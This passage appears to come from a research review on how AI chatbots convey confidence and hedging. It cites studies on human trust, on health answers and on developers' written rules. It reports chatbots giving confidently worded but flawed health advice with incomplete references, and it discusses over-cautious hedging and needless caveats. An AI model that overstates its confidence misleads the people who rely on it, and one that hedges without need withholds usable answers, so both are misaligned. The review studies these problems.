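Readers also judge an AI's confidence by what they see it do and what they already believe about it. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments with 506 participants in total. Participants watched a person or a machine make a series of choices and rated how confident each seemed, from 0 to 100.

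In the first, the task was to find a faint striped pattern hidden in one of two noisy images. Participants attributed more confidence to choices that were fast, correct or easy. They also attributed more to a robot than to another person (54.2 compared with 45.7), although the same rules generated both behaviours. The result held when the researchers called the machine "a computer algorithm" and showed no picture of it. The difference was smaller (63.2 compared with 59.1) on a general-knowledge task, which was to choose the country with the larger or smaller population.

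A further experiment tested whether people acted on this impression. Participants made a choice, saw an adviser's choice, and could then change their own. They changed it more often when the disagreeing adviser was an algorithm.

Prior belief explains at least part of the effect. In the last experiment, participants first watched one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. The two then performed equally well, but participants still attributed more confidence to the one with the better record (58.9 compared with 55.1). In the first experiment, the extra confidence participants attributed to the robot shrank as they watched more of its choices.

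If these findings carry over to chatbots, the same unhedged sentence may sound more certain from a machine than from a person. Response time could also mislead readers, since a system that samples ten answers before replying might seem less sure than one that immediately returns its first guess. The faithfulness scores discussed earlier would not capture these effects, because the judge model is given only the wording.

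It is uncertain whether these findings apply to chatbot answers, because participants watched choices and read no chatbot text. Participants also attributed no extra confidence to machines overall when the task was to name the emotion on a face, and Colombatto and Fleming suggest that people don't expect machines to be especially good at such judgements. Readers may therefore attribute less extra confidence to a chatbot on a contested question than on a question of fact.

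### False confidence in health answers

The damage done by chatbots' confident errors depends on how often they occur and on what readers do next. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) describes a *BMJ Open* study relevant to the first point. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

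Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) explains that the researchers designed their prompts to push the models towards misinformation or harmful advice, so the combined figure of 49.6% is not an error rate for ordinary health questions. The chatbots are also more than a year old.

The chatbots' tone and references made these errors harder to catch. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning about "authoritative-sounding but potentially flawed responses". Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports that chatbots asked for scientific references supplied about 81% of the number requested, but the median completeness score was only 40%. No chatbot produced a fully accurate and complete list. Readers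 who doubted an answer and tried to check its sources would often have had trouble finding them.

Experts rated these answers, and the study did not measure what patients would have done with them. The best evidence here on that question comes from Kim and colleagues, whose participants also answered medical questions. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its answers without hedges were about half as accurate as those who had no AI. This result still does not measure harm to health, because participants were answering set questions, not deciding about their own symptoms.

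The *BMJ Open* figures also don't show how many of the errors a better hedge could have flagged. Each chatbot answered each question only once, so nobody can tell whether a second answer would have contradicted the first, as some did in Full Fact's daily test.

Relying on an AI may also make people feel surer of themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants whose responses more closely resembled the AI's advice ended up more confident in both the AI and themselves. This is a correlation, and it may partly be because people who trust AI more also copy from it more. Participants who took advice wrote more detailed responses, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

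### Right answers lost to hedging

Too little confidence can also mislead people. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied people who received recommendations from an AI along with its confidence. High confidence made them more likely to accept a recommendation even when it was wrong. Low confidence that didn't match the AI's accuracy led them to reject recommendations that were right. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that an impersonal hedge on a right answer lowered participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%.

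The size of the loss depends on the phrase. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) recorded how often people relied on an answer introduced in different ways:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's…" | 0% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's…" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's…" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's…" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's…" | 92% |

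All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. Chance could easily explain the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the one between "not completely sure" and "completely sure".

If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident that the answer is 1931 and says "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's 1931," these figures suggest that almost nobody would use the answer, even though such answers are right six times in ten. With a phrase this weak, hedging loses most of its advantage over abstaining. "I'm pretty sure" would convey 60% confidence better. It can still be sensible not to rely on an answer at that confidence, for example when the reader is about to have the date engraved.

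Frequent hedging can also make people less willing to use a system. In Kim and colleagues' study, willingness was 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, compared with 3.25 without hedges. One participant who saw the first-person hedges called the system "very non-committal in its answers" and didn't feel able to trust it.

Readers may stop noticing a warning they see all the time. People mention this drawback most often, but it is the least well measured. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study saw only four hedged answers each, in a session of about 20 minutes. The study shows a general loss of trust after a few hedges, but it did not test whether people would ignore the hundredth. Testing that would require following the same users for weeks.

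### Do users want decisive answers?

A developer might object that users prefer firm answers and will leave for a competitor that gives them. There is some support for this, since Fregosi and colleagues found that people rated the AI as more useful when it expressed high confidence. If preference training works as Steyvers and colleagues suspect, it builds the same preference into the model.

But users don't seem to object to every hedge. Fregosi and colleagues also found higher ratings when the AI's confidence was well calibrated. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Radensky and colleagues with a music recommender, in which accurate confidence signals increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance. In Kim and colleagues' own study, willingness to use the system was 3.36 with impersonal hedges, slightly higher than in the group without hedges.

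An assistant can also hedge only the doubtful detail, as Yona and colleagues suggest: "The bridge has three spans and carries two lanes of traffic. It probably opened in 1931, though 1932 is possible." This is more decisive than "I'm not sure, but here is what I found", and the reader can see exactly what to look up. Vasconcelos and colleagues studied highlighting only the uncertain parts of an AI's output in code completion, and Spatharioti and colleagues did so in search. Kim and colleagues, who cite both studies, consider the results promising, particularly when the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated.

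Hedging one claim can imply that the rest of the reply is reliable. In Kim and colleagues' impersonal group, participants were right on 32.8% of the questions where the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing hedges on other questions had not made them more careful. If the model has learned the wrong number of spans and repeats it in every sample, a reply that hedges only the year gives the reader no reason to check the number of spans.

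### Developers' written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave, and both address the two risks. The companies revise these documents, so the wording may have changed since the versions described here.

The 2025 versions of the Model Spec tell the model to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does. The model should preferably use everyday language rather than percentages unless someone asks for a number, and it should avoid excessive hedging. The Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

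Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution does not rank overconfidence or underconfidence as the worse error. It lists needless caveats and vague answers among the faults of an over-cautious assistant.

OpenAI's ranking doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because an answer's rank depends on whether it is right, which isn't known beforehand. Suppose a confident right answer scores 4, a hedged right answer 3, no answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a confident wrong answer 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, stating it confidently earns 4p on average and hedging earns 1 + 2p. Above p = 0.5 the confident answer scores highest, and below it giving no answer does, so hedging is never the single best choice. If a confident wrong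 answer scores −4 instead of 0, the order stays the same, but hedging becomes the best choice between 0.5 and about 0.83. The size of the penalty for confident errors, which the ranking doesn't specify, matters more than the order.

Anthropic's standard leaves open which measure counts as the model's confidence. Token probabilities, agreement between samples and stated confidence can all differ, as earlier sections showed. Under the constitution, Claude's final answer should follow from its reasoning. This would rule out a reply of 1931 after the model concluded 1932 in its trace, but it would not clearly require the reply to mention a year that the model had considered there and left unresolved.

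Neither document specifies when a reply should disclose that repeated samples or panel members gave different answers, how large a minority must be to warrant mention, or whether the reply should name the alternative. Under either document, "probably 1931" would be acceptable whether the other samples all gave 1932 or each gave a different year.
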